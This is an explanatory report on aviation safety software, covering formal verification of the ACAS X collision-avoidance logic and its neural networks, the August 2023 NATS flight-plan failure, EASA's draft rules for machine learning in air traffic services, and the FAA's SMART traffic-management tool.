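A proof can cover every encounter of a given kind, while simulation only tests a sample. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published such proofs for ACAS X in 2015. They used hybrid systems, which model discrete decisions, such as issuing an advisory, together with continuous motion. They assumed that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, and that the pilot responds within a known delay and with a known minimum acceleration. From these assumptions they derived a formula for the states in which an advisory keeps the aircraft apart, and checked the derivation with a theorem prover.

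The idea is easiest to see when both aircraft are level at the same altitude and one receives an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With the response that TCAS assumes, the pilot takes five seconds to react and another 3.1 to reach that rate, by which time the aircraft has gained 39 feet. The time needed to gain 100 feet is

5 + 3.1 + (100 − 39) ÷ 25 ≈ 10.5 seconds.

An order given 11 seconds before the aircraft get within 500 feet of each other horizontally is therefore safe under these assumptions, but one given 10 seconds before is not. The theorem covers all combinations of speed, distance and altitude.

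Jeannin and colleagues then compared their formula with a development version of the table. They found states in which the table's advisory could still lead to a near-collision even if the pilot followed it as assumed. Some of these were not defects, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an advisory a few seconds later, and the team extended its proofs to allow for a follow-up advisory. The comparison gave the developers exact states to examine that random simulation might never have produced.

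Assuming that the other aircraft flies straight is a serious weakness, because ACAS X is supposed to handle aircraft that turn or climb unexpectedly. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may change course. The proofs give conditions under which the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision.

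### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also order turns. Its turning logic needs seven state variables, including both speeds, the distance and the angles between the aircraft, so its tables take up several gigabytes. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce them. The prototype has 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

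Each network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, so all 45 need only two or three megabytes. However, the networks only approximate the table, and nobody can tell by reading a network's numbers whether it gives a dangerous order between the points engineers tested.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues (a different Katz from the one in the survey cited above), presented a program that could answer some questions of this kind. An engineer specifies a region of inputs, such as "the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching", and an output that must never occur there, such as "clear of conflict". The program either finds an input in the region that produces the forbidden output or proves that none exists.

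The difficulty comes from the network's units. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero if it is not (the unit is "off"). Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is linear, and standard methods can settle the question quickly. But 300 units can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex fixes a unit as on or off only when the calculation requires it, which for many units never happens.

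This let the program handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It proved several of the ten properties the researchers tested on the ACAS Xu prototype and found an input that violated at least one of them. Some runs took days, and some never finished.

These networks are now a routine benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both used the ten properties, which make 186 problems because four of them apply to all 45 networks. The organisers allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

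A verification program can itself contain a bug, so some programs now write out each proof for a separate checker. These proofs can be very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways of shortening them on six sets of problems, including ACAS Xu.

An engineer also learns little from a single counterexample about how often the network fails. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability of an unsafe output. On the ACAS Xu networks, these limits were closer together than those from an earlier tool, ProbStar, and took a similar time to compute. They still depend on how likely the engineer thinks each input is.

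Two other approaches keep the original table in use. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores the table as a network of yes-or-no questions, with only one copy of each repeated branch. The compression loses no information, so engineers can check properties on the actual logic instead of an approximation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) divides the possible inputs into boxes and tests whether the neural network is guaranteed to agree with the table throughout each box. Where agreement is not guaranteed, the aircraft uses the stored table entry. The paper also links this evidence to the objectives of AS6983, a forthcoming standard for machine learning in aviation.

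These two approaches look more useful for certification than faster proofs of the ten properties. A network can satisfy all ten and still give a bad order in a situation that none of them covers. Agreement with the table covers every situation, but a network that agrees with the table also repeats any fault in it.

### What the proofs assume

All these proofs assume that the inputs are correct. Older transponders report altitude in steps of 100 feet, as large as the vertical distance that defines a near-collision, and the bearing to another aircraft is even less accurate. A network proven to give the right order for the position it receives may still give the wrong one if the other aircraft is somewhere else. The averaging in ACAS X helps with this, but only if the tracking software estimates its own errors realistically.

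The model of behaviour can also be wrong. The Boston radar recordings showed that pilots often respond to TCAS later or more gently than its logic assumes. A pilot who took ten seconds to start the climb in the example above would need 15.5 seconds to gain 100 feet, not 10.5, and the guarantee would no longer apply. ACAS X allows for a range of delays, which should make it more robust, but its table is optimal only for the delays and accelerations in the model. The model can also leave something out, as it did for the parallel approaches.

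Dynamic programming finds the best policy for a given set of costs, but no proof can show that the costs are right. In the small example, changing the cost of an order was enough to change the best policy from waiting to climbing immediately. Choosing the costs for ACAS X took 15 months of simulation and adjustment, and regulators, pilots' associations and manufacturers all had an interest in the balance between safety and unnecessary alerts. Part of the judgement that TCAS designers put into rules now goes into choosing these costs. The costs are easier to change than the rules were, but it is harder to tell from them what the aircraft will do.

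### Approved but not yet in service

RTCA, the US body in which industry and regulators agree on aviation equipment standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The current standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, is DO-385A, and an FAA order sets out how manufacturers comply with it. US and European regulators allow its use.

Airlines have not yet installed it. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reported in June that only one major avionics company, ACSS, appeared to be making this type of equipment. The table shows the status AIN described, with future dates from ACSS.

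| Variant | Aircraft | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners and other aircraft that must now carry TCAS II | Approved in Europe but not deployed; expected between 2035 and 2040 |
| ACAS Xu | Uncrewed aircraft | Certification planned for 2027 |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | Standard not yet published; certification planned for about 2029 |

Airliners are the last to get ACAS X because existing rules require ACAS Xa only on entirely new aircraft types. New aircraft of an existing type can still leave the factory with TCAS.

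The pressure to move faster on ACAS X comes from a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. The Air Current noted that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in its final report, recommended for the first time that the FAA make ACAS X compulsory.

As now designed, ACAS Xa would not have helped in that accident. Like TCAS, it gives no resolution advisories close to the ground, so the airliner's crew would have received only a traffic alert. The NTSB has therefore also asked the FAA to study whether advisories could safely begin at lower altitudes. More advisories near airports would probably mean more false alarms when crews are busy landing or taking off. A prototype of ACAS Xr on the helicopter did better in a simulation described in FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, alerting its crew 73 seconds before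 the collision.

The FAA agreed to work on the standards but, according to The Air Current, did not commit to requiring ACAS X. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in March 2026 would require it. According to a summary from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026), airlines and some other operators would have to switch to ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now have TCAS.

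On 17 November 2026, House and Senate leaders announced an agreement in principle on aviation safety legislation, but Congress had not yet passed it. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the legislation would require many more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The equipment would give pilots better information about nearby traffic but no orders to climb or descend. The report does not mention ACAS X.

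## The UK flight-plan failure of August 2023

Controllers depend on software to know hours ahead which aircraft are coming, when, and by what route. In Britain that software stopped at 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for flying. Staff had to enter flight plans by hand for almost six hours.

NATS, the company that controls traffic over most of the UK, published its first account of the failure a week later (NATS, 2023). An outside panel wrote the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which describes in more detail how a single flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris caused the failure, even though the plan complied with all the rules.

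### A route that ended before it began

An airline files its route as a list of waypoints, which are map points that each have a short code. EUROCONTROL adds more waypoints along the European part and sends both the filed and the expanded route to the countries concerned. At NATS, a program called FPRSA-R extracts the UK part and passes it to the system that supplies controllers' screens.

In a simplified example of the failure, an aircraft flies from A to Z, entering UK airspace at N and leaving it at X. Two places share the code K, one far to the west of the UK and one just to the east.

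- Filed route: A, K, N, Z
- Expanded route: A, K, N, P, X, Q, K, Z

The airline filed only the western K, and EUROCONTROL added the eastern one. The program then works as follows:

1. Find the UK entry and exit points in the expanded route. They are N and X.
2. Find N in the filed route. It is in third place.
3. Look for X in the filed route, searching backwards from the end. It isn't there, which is normal, because airlines need not list exit points.
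4. Try the next point after X in the expanded route, which is Q. It isn't in the filed route either.
5. Try the next point, K. The filed route has a K, in second place.
6. Extract the part of the filed route from N to K. This is impossible, because K comes before N.

On 28 August, FPRSA-R, the software that processes flight plans, received a plan for a flight that would enter UK airspace at APSOV and leave it at SITET. It could not find SITET in the filed route, so it searched for the waypoints that followed. The next one, ETRAT, was also missing, but the software found a match for the one after that, DVL. That code is used for both Deauville in northern France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight was due to pass Deauville after leaving the UK, but the software matched the code to Devil's Lake, and so placed the flight's exit from UK airspace before its entry.

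The fix is to accept a match in step 5 only if it comes after N. The program would then reject the western K, move on to Z and extract the route from N to Z, which contains the whole UK part.

Small changes to the plan would also have prevented the failure. If the airline had filed X, step 3 would have found it. If it had filed the eastern K as well as the western one, the backward search would have reached the eastern one first. NATS counted six conditions that a plan had to meet at once to cause the failure. The flight had operated before without trouble because its exact track varied from day to day.

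The panel estimated that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. International standards keep such pairs far apart, and Deauville and Devil's Lake are separated by about 4,000 nautical miles. At that distance, a person would notice at once if one were mistaken for the other, but a program that compares only the codes would not.

### The missing check

NATS had anticipated duplicate codes. Its design guide for FPRSA-R contained the logic that would have prevented the failure, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed it when writing the software. Testers then checked the program's overall output on many past and simulated flight plans, none of which exposed the omission.

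Both companies argued that nobody could reasonably have found the problem before the system entered service, and pointed out that it had processed over 15 million plans. But by the same arithmetic as for failure-free hours, 15 million plans without a failure show only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 5 million. NATS took just under five years to process 15 million plans, so its record was compatible with a failure about every 20 months.

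Much of that record also came from different software. In June 2024 NATS discovered that the original 2018 version had a separate check that would have detected the nonsensical result, allowing the software to send the plan to staff and keep running. Frequentis Comsoft substantially rewrote the program in 2021 to handle a change in Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check. The CAA had not audited that change because it thought a significant safety risk was unlikely.

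The design guide already described the problem of duplicate codes, and a route as short as the toy example would have been enough to test for it, even though nobody could have predicted this particular flight. The panel also expected the two companies to have tested that requirement.

### Six hours by hand

| Time | Event | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 | FPRSA-R and its backup stop | No limit |
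| 8:59 | Engineers on site try restarting the software | No limit |
| 9:06 | They contact a specialist on call at home | No limit |
| 11:00 | First limit takes effect | 360 |
| 11:47 | Specialist arrives, delayed by road traffic | 360 |
| 12:30 | NATS tightens the limit | 60 |
| 12:32 | Stored flight plans run out | 60 |
| 12:39 | NATS engineers speak to the manufacturer | 60 |
| 12:58 | Manufacturer tells them how to isolate the plan | 60 |
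| 13:00 | NATS tightens the limit again | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 18:03 | Last restrictions end | No limit |

Restarting FPRSA-R could not fix the failure. A message switch delivers flight plans to FPRSA-R and keeps each one in a queue until FPRSA-R confirms that it has processed the plan. FPRSA-R stopped before it could confirm this plan, so the switch sent it again after every restart. The engineers had put new messages on hold, but they did not know that this plan was waiting in a different queue. They understood each system well but not the connection between them. The manufacturer understood that connection and found a solution within 20 minutes of the first call.

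Meanwhile, staff at seven terminals entered about 60 plans an hour, whereas the software handled 700 to 800 at busy times. NATS also had stored flight plans for the next four hours, but these began to go out of date immediately because aircraft change speed, height and route. Staff therefore prioritised updating the plans of aircraft already in the air.

NATS had to restrict traffic before the store ran out, because flights from America take off many hours before they reach Britain and the restrictions apply only to aircraft still on the ground in Europe. NATS concluded that a larger store would not help much, since more of it would be out of date by the time controllers needed it.

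A larger staff would have helped, but NATS estimated that it would take about 200 more people, costing £10.75 million a year, to replace 80% of the software's capacity, and with more typing errors. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million. On those figures, the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented a failure of this size every seven to nine years. The panel agreed that hiring them was not worthwhile.

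According to NATS, 5,592 flights used UK airspace that day instead of the 7,536 it had forecast, and the restrictions delayed 575 of them by an average of nearly two hours. The effects on passengers were much wider, because aircraft and crews ended up in the wrong places. The CAA estimated that cancellations affected about 300,000 people, delays of over three hours affected another 95,000, and shorter delays affected at least 300,000 more. Some passengers did not get home until the following weekend.

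### Wrong data or no data

Engineers distinguish between integrity, which means never passing on wrong data, and availability, which means continuing to work. FPRSA-R's designers put integrity first. When the program could not process the route, it raised a "critical exception", disconnected itself and alerted the engineers.

NATS checked its radar data and safety reports and found no safety incident resulting from the failure, so in that narrow sense stopping worked. It was a defensible choice because most flights that have not yet taken off can wait. Stopping a collision-avoidance system would be more dangerous, because the aircraft it protects keep moving.

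However, stopping protects only against errors the software detects. If the wrong waypoint had come after the entry point, FPRSA-R might have passed a plausible but incorrect route to controllers.

A long stoppage also creates dangers. As the stored plans went out of date, controllers were increasingly likely to get calls from aircraft they had no data for, and they would have had to enter the details themselves while keeping other aircraft apart. The traffic limits prevented this, so safety that day depended on people cutting traffic to a level they could handle.

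Airlines and passengers bore most of the cost. The panel estimated the airlines' costs at about £65 million, while NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its delay targets. NATS argued that making it liable for much more might discourage it from restricting traffic when necessary for safety. The panel disagreed, since safety already comes first in the law, the company's licence and its culture. NATS's argument is somewhat convincing for decisions made during an emergency, but much less so for the quality of software it bought years earlier.

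### Why the backup failed too

The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room. But it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, received the same plan and reached the same impossible result. Both systems stopped within 20 seconds.

A second copy helps against broken hardware but not against a shared software fault, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on a given day, independently of the other, the chance that both break down is one in a million. If there is also a 100-in-a-million chance that a plan arrives which the software cannot handle, stopping both machines, the chance of losing both rises to about 101 in a million. With a third identical machine, the chance of losing all three would still be about 100 in a million.

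The simplest alternative would have been to set the single plan aside for a person to handle. The plan arrived about four hours before the aircraft was due in UK airspace, and one person took about seven minutes to process a plan by hand, based on a rate of 60 plans an hour across seven terminals.

The companies gave the panel three reasons for not designing FPRSA-R this way:

- The error occurred before the program had finished the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue.
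- The program could not tell whether the fault affected one plan or many.
- Later messages update earlier ones, so losing a plan could corrupt the updates that follow.

None of these looks decisive. The design caused the difficulty with the queue, and the 2018 version could have sent this plan to staff. The program could deal with a wider fault by setting aside the first plan but stopping if several more failed soon afterwards. It could also hold back all later messages about the same flight until a person had entered the original plan. After lengthy discussions, the panel concluded that the design should have isolated such data. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received a plan that had already stopped the main system.

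Running different software on the backup costs more, and the benefit is less certain. NATS does this for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but neither company knew of any air traffic provider that did so for flight plans. It might well have prevented this failure, because a second team following the design guide could have included the logic that Frequentis Comsoft missed. But separate teams can make the same mistake, especially where their instructions are unclear.

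Using different software for the backup can also weaken integrity. If the main program rejects a plan and the backup accepts it, the backup may be right, or it may have missed a real error. Keeping the previous version as a backup would be cheaper, but the 2018 version might not have handled the new Scottish airspace. Isolating the rejected plan is the better remedy because it keeps the system running without relying on a doubtful result.

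### Thirty-four recommendations

NATS began filtering out similar plans soon after the failure and installed a permanent fix in September 2023. The panel's 34 recommendations covered much more than this fault. The panel asked NATS to review its software testing, its use of different software in backup systems and its arrangements for working without automation. It also wanted suitably skilled engineers on site at busy times and earlier warnings to airlines. It asked the CAA to consider loss of capacity as well as safety when choosing which systems to audit, and to strengthen NATS's financial incentives to avoid such failures. Many of the others dealt with the treatment of passengers.

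The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) reports that, by December 2025, 32 recommendations were complete or "embedded" in continuing work. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) closed the last two in June 2026. One concerned NATS's contingency arrangements, and the other concerned a forum for senior managers from NATS and its customers.

Some recommendations marked "embedded" are unfinished. The decision on NATS's financial incentives is due in 2028, and the government had not yet changed the law to give the CAA stronger powers to protect passengers. The CAA also marked the review of backup software as complete without saying which systems now use different programs. The panel thought FPRSA-R should isolate bad data, but this was not one of the 34 recommendations. However, the CAA promised in 2024 to make sure the program could keep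 running after other unexpected errors.

### A cut cable in New Jersey

On 21 September 2026, the day the FAA launched an AI tool called SMART, a physical failure cut off an air traffic facility in Philadelphia that also handles flights to Newark. Ryan (2026), in *Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic*, reported the same day that the main telecommunications circuit had failed and the backup fibre was severed. The FAA later said it had switched to the backup a day earlier because of error messages on the main circuit, and a railway contractor had then accidentally cut the backup, according to Reuters' *US FAA says error messages in telecommunications circuit prompted shift to backup*. About 9,500 flights were late or cancelled, and Newark had no commercial arrivals for about eight hours, according to Travel Noire's *How A Cut Fiber-Optic Cable Helped Disrupt Thousands Of Flights Across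 America*. Unlike the British failure, this one had two separate causes, and the facility had no spare line while engineers worked on the main circuit. Different software would not have helped, but a third line along another route could have kept the facility connected. Less than two months later, a telecommunications outage at all the US en route control centres halted departures nationwide, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026).

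## Rules for machine learning in air traffic services, and the FAA's SMART tool

One missing rule caused the British flight-plan failure, and people could later find it by comparing the program with its design guide. That check is not possible with a machine learning model, because nobody writes the rules it follows. Instead, developers give the model many examples and a measure of error, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the error is small.

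The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has spent several years working out what evidence could replace that comparison, and its rules are still in draft. The FAA began using an AI planning tool called SMART in September 2026 and extended it to the whole country seven weeks later, before the planned validation period had ended.

### Where requirement tracing breaks down

Under DO-178C and a similar standard for ground systems, engineers trace each requirement to a part of the design, then to lines of code and to tests. They also trace each line back to a requirement, because a line that serves none may do something nobody intended.

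A conflict alert might have to warn a controller when two aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other in the next two minutes. In ordinary software, a programmer writes a comparison for each number, and a tester tries 4.9 and 5.1 miles. In a neural network trained on past encounters, the 5-mile limit is spread across thousands of weights. Each weight also affects alerts in other situations, so retraining the network to fix one mistake can cause another.

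Testers of ordinary software also measure how much of the code their tests have run. They would learn almost nothing about a neural network this way, because the program that runs it is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a single input makes it execute nearly every line.

The ACAS Xu networks are an unusually easy case because engineers have a table that gives the intended answer for every input. Most trained models have no such table. Developers usually train a model because they can't write down the right answer for every situation. For example, they can't list in advance how fast a particular aircraft will climb on a particular day.

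In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) accepts that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. It adds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. The evidence therefore has to cover both.

### Levels of authority

EASA first classifies an AI system by how much it decides. At Level 0, AI processes information that is not linked to a decision. Level 1 is assistance to a person, Level 2 is teaming between a person and an AI system, and Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human intervention. Levels 1 to 3 each have two sub-levels, and the same tool can fall into any of them depending on how a control centre uses it. The table shows this for a tool that resolves conflicts between aircraft.

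| Level | Division of work | What the conflict tool does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | AI helps a person gather or analyse information | Marks two aircraft that are likely to lose separation |
| 1B | AI helps a person decide | Lists possible instructions; the controller chooses one and gives it by radio |
| 2A | Cooperation: AI acts at a person's direction | Solves a conflict when the controller tells it to, sends the instruction by data link and reports back |
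| 2B | Collaboration: person and AI share the task and adjust who does what | Handles some conflicts itself while the controller supervises and takes others |
| 3A | AI acts by itself, with a person as a safeguard | Handles all conflicts and alerts a controller when it needs help |
| 3B | AI acts without supervision | Handles all conflicts with nobody watching |

A tool that only proposes resolutions is therefore Level 1B. The controller is in the loop, because no aircraft turns until the controller tells it to. If the centre connects the same model to a data link and lets it send instructions, the tool moves to Level 2, which EASA describes as AI systems taking decisions automatically under human oversight. The AI agents in Project Bluebird, a British research programme, would also rank higher than 1B because they issue instructions themselves, in simulation.

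The weakness of this scale is that it records what the controller is allowed to do, which may be more than the controller has time to do. Suppose the tool makes 40 proposals an hour and a proper check of each takes 90 seconds. Checking them all would take the whole hour and leave no time to talk to pilots. The controller will therefore accept many proposals unchecked, and experiments on automation bias suggest that people do this even when they have time to check. The tool would then operate close to Level 2B, although it would still be classified as 1B.

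The amount of evidence required depends on both the level and how much harm a wrong output could do. EASA would exempt some tools from the full process. A tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on that output in safety-related work without such a check.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA calls its substitute for requirement tracing "learning assurance". Its 2024 guidance for Levels 1 and 2, in which EASA applies the method to several examples, includes a model that predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend. A conflict tool needs such predictions, since an aircraft that climbs more slowly than expected may still be in another's way. For that model the steps would run roughly as follows:

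1. **Requirements and domain.** The developers state how accurate the predictions must be and under what conditions, such as aircraft types, altitudes and weather. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" for those of the trained part.
2. **Data.** They collect past flights, correct errors and check that the data covers the whole domain in realistic proportions. They then split it into training, validation and test sets.
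3. **Training plan.** They choose the type of model, the training method and the measures of success before they see results.
4. **Training.** The program adjusts the weights on the training set. The developers compare candidate models on the validation set.
5. **Verification of the model.** They run the chosen model on the test set, which has played no part in training. They also check that small changes in the input, such as a slightly wrong wind, do not produce large changes in the prediction.
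6. **Implementation.** They convert the model for the computers in the control centre, often with less precise arithmetic, and check that the converted version still performs as required.
7. **Monitoring in service.** They compare predictions with what aircraft actually do, and watch for conditions outside the domain.

These steps help prevent mistakes that make a model look more accurate than it is, such as testing it on the flights it learned from. They don't prove that the model is right everywhere. Verification still relies on the same calculation used for failure-free hours. To show with 95% confidence that the model makes a serious error on fewer than one flight in 10,000, the developers need about 30,000 test flights without a serious error.

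Such a total can hide a high error rate in a small group of flights. If one aircraft type accounts for 0.1% of traffic, only about 30 of those 30,000 flights will involve it. Thirty flights without an error show only that the error rate for that type is below about 10%, so a statement that a model is "99.99% accurate" is of little use to a regulator on its own. The developers can collect more flights of that type, or they can exclude it from the domain and have the tool alert controllers when it cannot help.

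Monitoring works much better for some models than for others. A climb rate prediction is easy to score because the aircraft's actual height can be checked within minutes. If airlines started climbing more slowly to save fuel, the growing errors would soon show that the model was out of date. A proposed conflict resolution is harder to score because, if the controller follows it and the aircraft stay apart, nobody knows whether they would have stayed apart anyway or whether another instruction would have worked better.

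When monitoring reveals a problem, the developers may retrain the model, but they must then verify the new version. A model that kept learning in service would keep changing after it was verified, so EASA's guidance and the FAA's approach both treat continuous learning as a separate, harder problem.

### Explanations and the controller's role

EASA separates explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for the person using the tool. An engineer investigating why the model predicted a climb incorrectly can take a week to study recordings of every input. A controller with two minutes needs a short explanation, such as the aircraft in conflict, the expected miss distance with and without the proposed turn, and how uncertain the prediction is.

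Such a display explains the traffic situation more than how the model works. That may be enough, because a controller can check whether a turn leads into a third aircraft without knowing how the model found the turn. But the display helps less when the prediction itself is wrong. If the model predicts that an aircraft will climb at 2,000 feet per minute and it actually climbs at 1,200, the proposed solution will still look safe on the display.

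The human-factors part of the guidance covers how people and the tool communicate and share work, and what happens when either makes an error or the tool fails. A design should let the controller notice and undo a bad choice. The tool should also hand work back early enough for the controller to take over, which is difficult if it has been handling more traffic than one person can. EASA told the Asian and Pacific regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that they should ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

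That is the right question, but Überlingen showed that it is hard to answer from documents alone. The Zurich controller had formal authority over both aircraft but lacked the equipment and time to use it well. An applicant would have to test controllers with the tool when equipment is degraded and time is short, as well as under normal conditions.

### Rules still in draft

EASA's March 2024 guidance is a concept paper that applicants can use in discussions with the agency, but it is not a regulation. On 10 November 2025 the agency published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. The proposal sets out detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. On 3 June 2026 the agency published a new version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03.

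The first proposal, from 2025, is generic, and EASA announced a second for 2026 to adapt the framework to particular parts of aviation. In its September paper, EASA listed the 2025 proposal and the new concept paper among its recent work, but not the second proposal. Until those rules are final, developers of conflict tools have a good idea of what EASA will ask for but no settled way to comply.

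A joint industry group of the European standards body EUROCAE and the American body SAE is responsible for a process standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. In 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still described it as forthcoming, under its earlier designation AS6983. The standard is meant to do for trained models what DO-178C does for ordinary software, with objectives for the data and the training as well as the code. Regulators could then accept compliance as evidence instead of negotiating each case from the beginning.

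The FAA relies on the same standards work. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It proposes to work within existing aviation safety requirements, starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. This looks sensible for aircraft equipment, where a manufacturer must satisfy the FAA before selling its product. For air traffic software, the FAA is also the customer and the operator, and outsiders depend on it to publish its assessments.

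### What pilots and controllers object to

Controllers' main objection concerns responsibility. A controller who accepts a machine's proposal has still given the instruction, so if two aircraft then lose separation, the controller could have to answer for an error they had no practical chance of finding. EASA's response is to require applicants to define a workable role for controllers, with training and a means of override. But it still lists who remains responsible under advanced automation as a question for regulators to ask.

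Pilots' unions have fought hardest against a related plan to let one pilot fly an airliner alone during cruise, with more automation. They argue that a second pilot catches errors and copes with emergencies that designers did not foresee. The unions largely won that argument, at least for present cockpits, when a 2025 study for EASA found insufficient evidence that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls.

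EASA defends AI in general by arguing that some applications reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods cannot provide. This is plausible for better forecasts of climb rates, which would give controllers fewer false alarms. The argument does not resolve the complaint about responsibility, because a person can still be held responsible for the rare mistakes of a tool that performs better than they do on average.

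When SMART was launched, the US controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation", according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. The union therefore declined to judge the tool's effect on controllers' work. This complaint is narrower than a claim that the tool is dangerous, but it is serious because controllers know about local practices that a developer may never find in the data.

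### What SMART recommends, and to whom

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) belongs to the strategic layer of collision prevention. The FAA awarded the contract in June 2026 to Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sells route-planning software to Alaska Airlines and other carriers. The $875 million usually given as SMART's price covers 12 years and includes a second, larger system, Flow Management Data and Services. That system will become the core technical system of the FAA's national Command Center, and the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes SMART as an enhancement within it.

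SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, airline schedules, airport capacity and controller staffing. It forecasts where too many aircraft will want the same airspace or runway, and recommends different routes or departure times. For example, it might suggest that a flight to Washington leave 15 minutes later or pass south of a storm. Davis (2026), in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, reports that the tool uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI.

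SMART's recommendations go to traffic managers, who manage the overall flow of traffic, not to the controllers who talk to pilots. Staff at a dedicated SMART centre review each recommendation first. It then goes through the Command Center to the local facility, where managers can reject it (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). Airlines also get advice on the routes they file and their schedules.

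It is unclear how much pressure that advice will put on airlines. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a Senate hearing that the FAA needed to manage traffic instead of letting airlines schedule as they liked. By October he was saying that SMART was not meant to "nationalise" their schedules, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026).

The FAA and its supplier say SMART does not control aircraft because it works mainly before departure, people decide on every recommendation, and it is separate from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft apart. The supplier's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision". On EASA's scale, SMART would be Level 1B.

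All this appears to be true, and it rules out the worst failure people imagine, that software turns two airliners towards each other. SMART can still affect safety indirectly. If it underestimates the traffic on a diversion route and managers accept its advice, a controller may be responsible for separating more aircraft than one person can handle. Traffic managers can hold aircraft on the ground, as NATS did in 2023, but only if they see the overload coming before the flights leave.

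### Fifty days of a ninety-day trial

SMART began limited operations on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. The same day, Don Beyer, the Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, said the FAA should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. He called on the agency to suspend SMART immediately.

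Beyer then talked to Bedford. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that the conversation had eased some of Beyer's worries. But a week later he helped lead a letter from more than two dozen House Democrats asking the FAA to pause SMART until it answered questions about testing and oversight. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he wanted the FAA to show that the tool was safe through controllers' feedback and independently verified tests.

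On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety risk assessments for SMART and its parent system. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they also asked whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety and reliability. They questioned the choice of Washington for a first trial because its airspace is crowded and a simpler region was available. A trial there would make more sense at a later stage of testing, when the FAA could reasonably argue that a tool for relieving congestion has to be tested where there is congestion.

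On 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centres. The FAA said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights around Washington, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

These figures are encouraging about efficiency but provide very little evidence about safety. They amount to fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time saved in total. Even if all 180 reroutes went perfectly, that would show only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1.7% of reroutes cause trouble. The time saved also depends on an estimate of how long each original route would have taken, which nobody can observe directly.

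The nationwide telecommunications outage came three days after the expansion and lasted nearly five hours. The timing led to speculation that SMART was involved. The FAA ruled this out, noting that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. The San Diego Union-Tribune's *Copper Wire and Paper Flight Tracking* reports that officials later blamed a contractor's work to replace a router at an airport in Arkansas.

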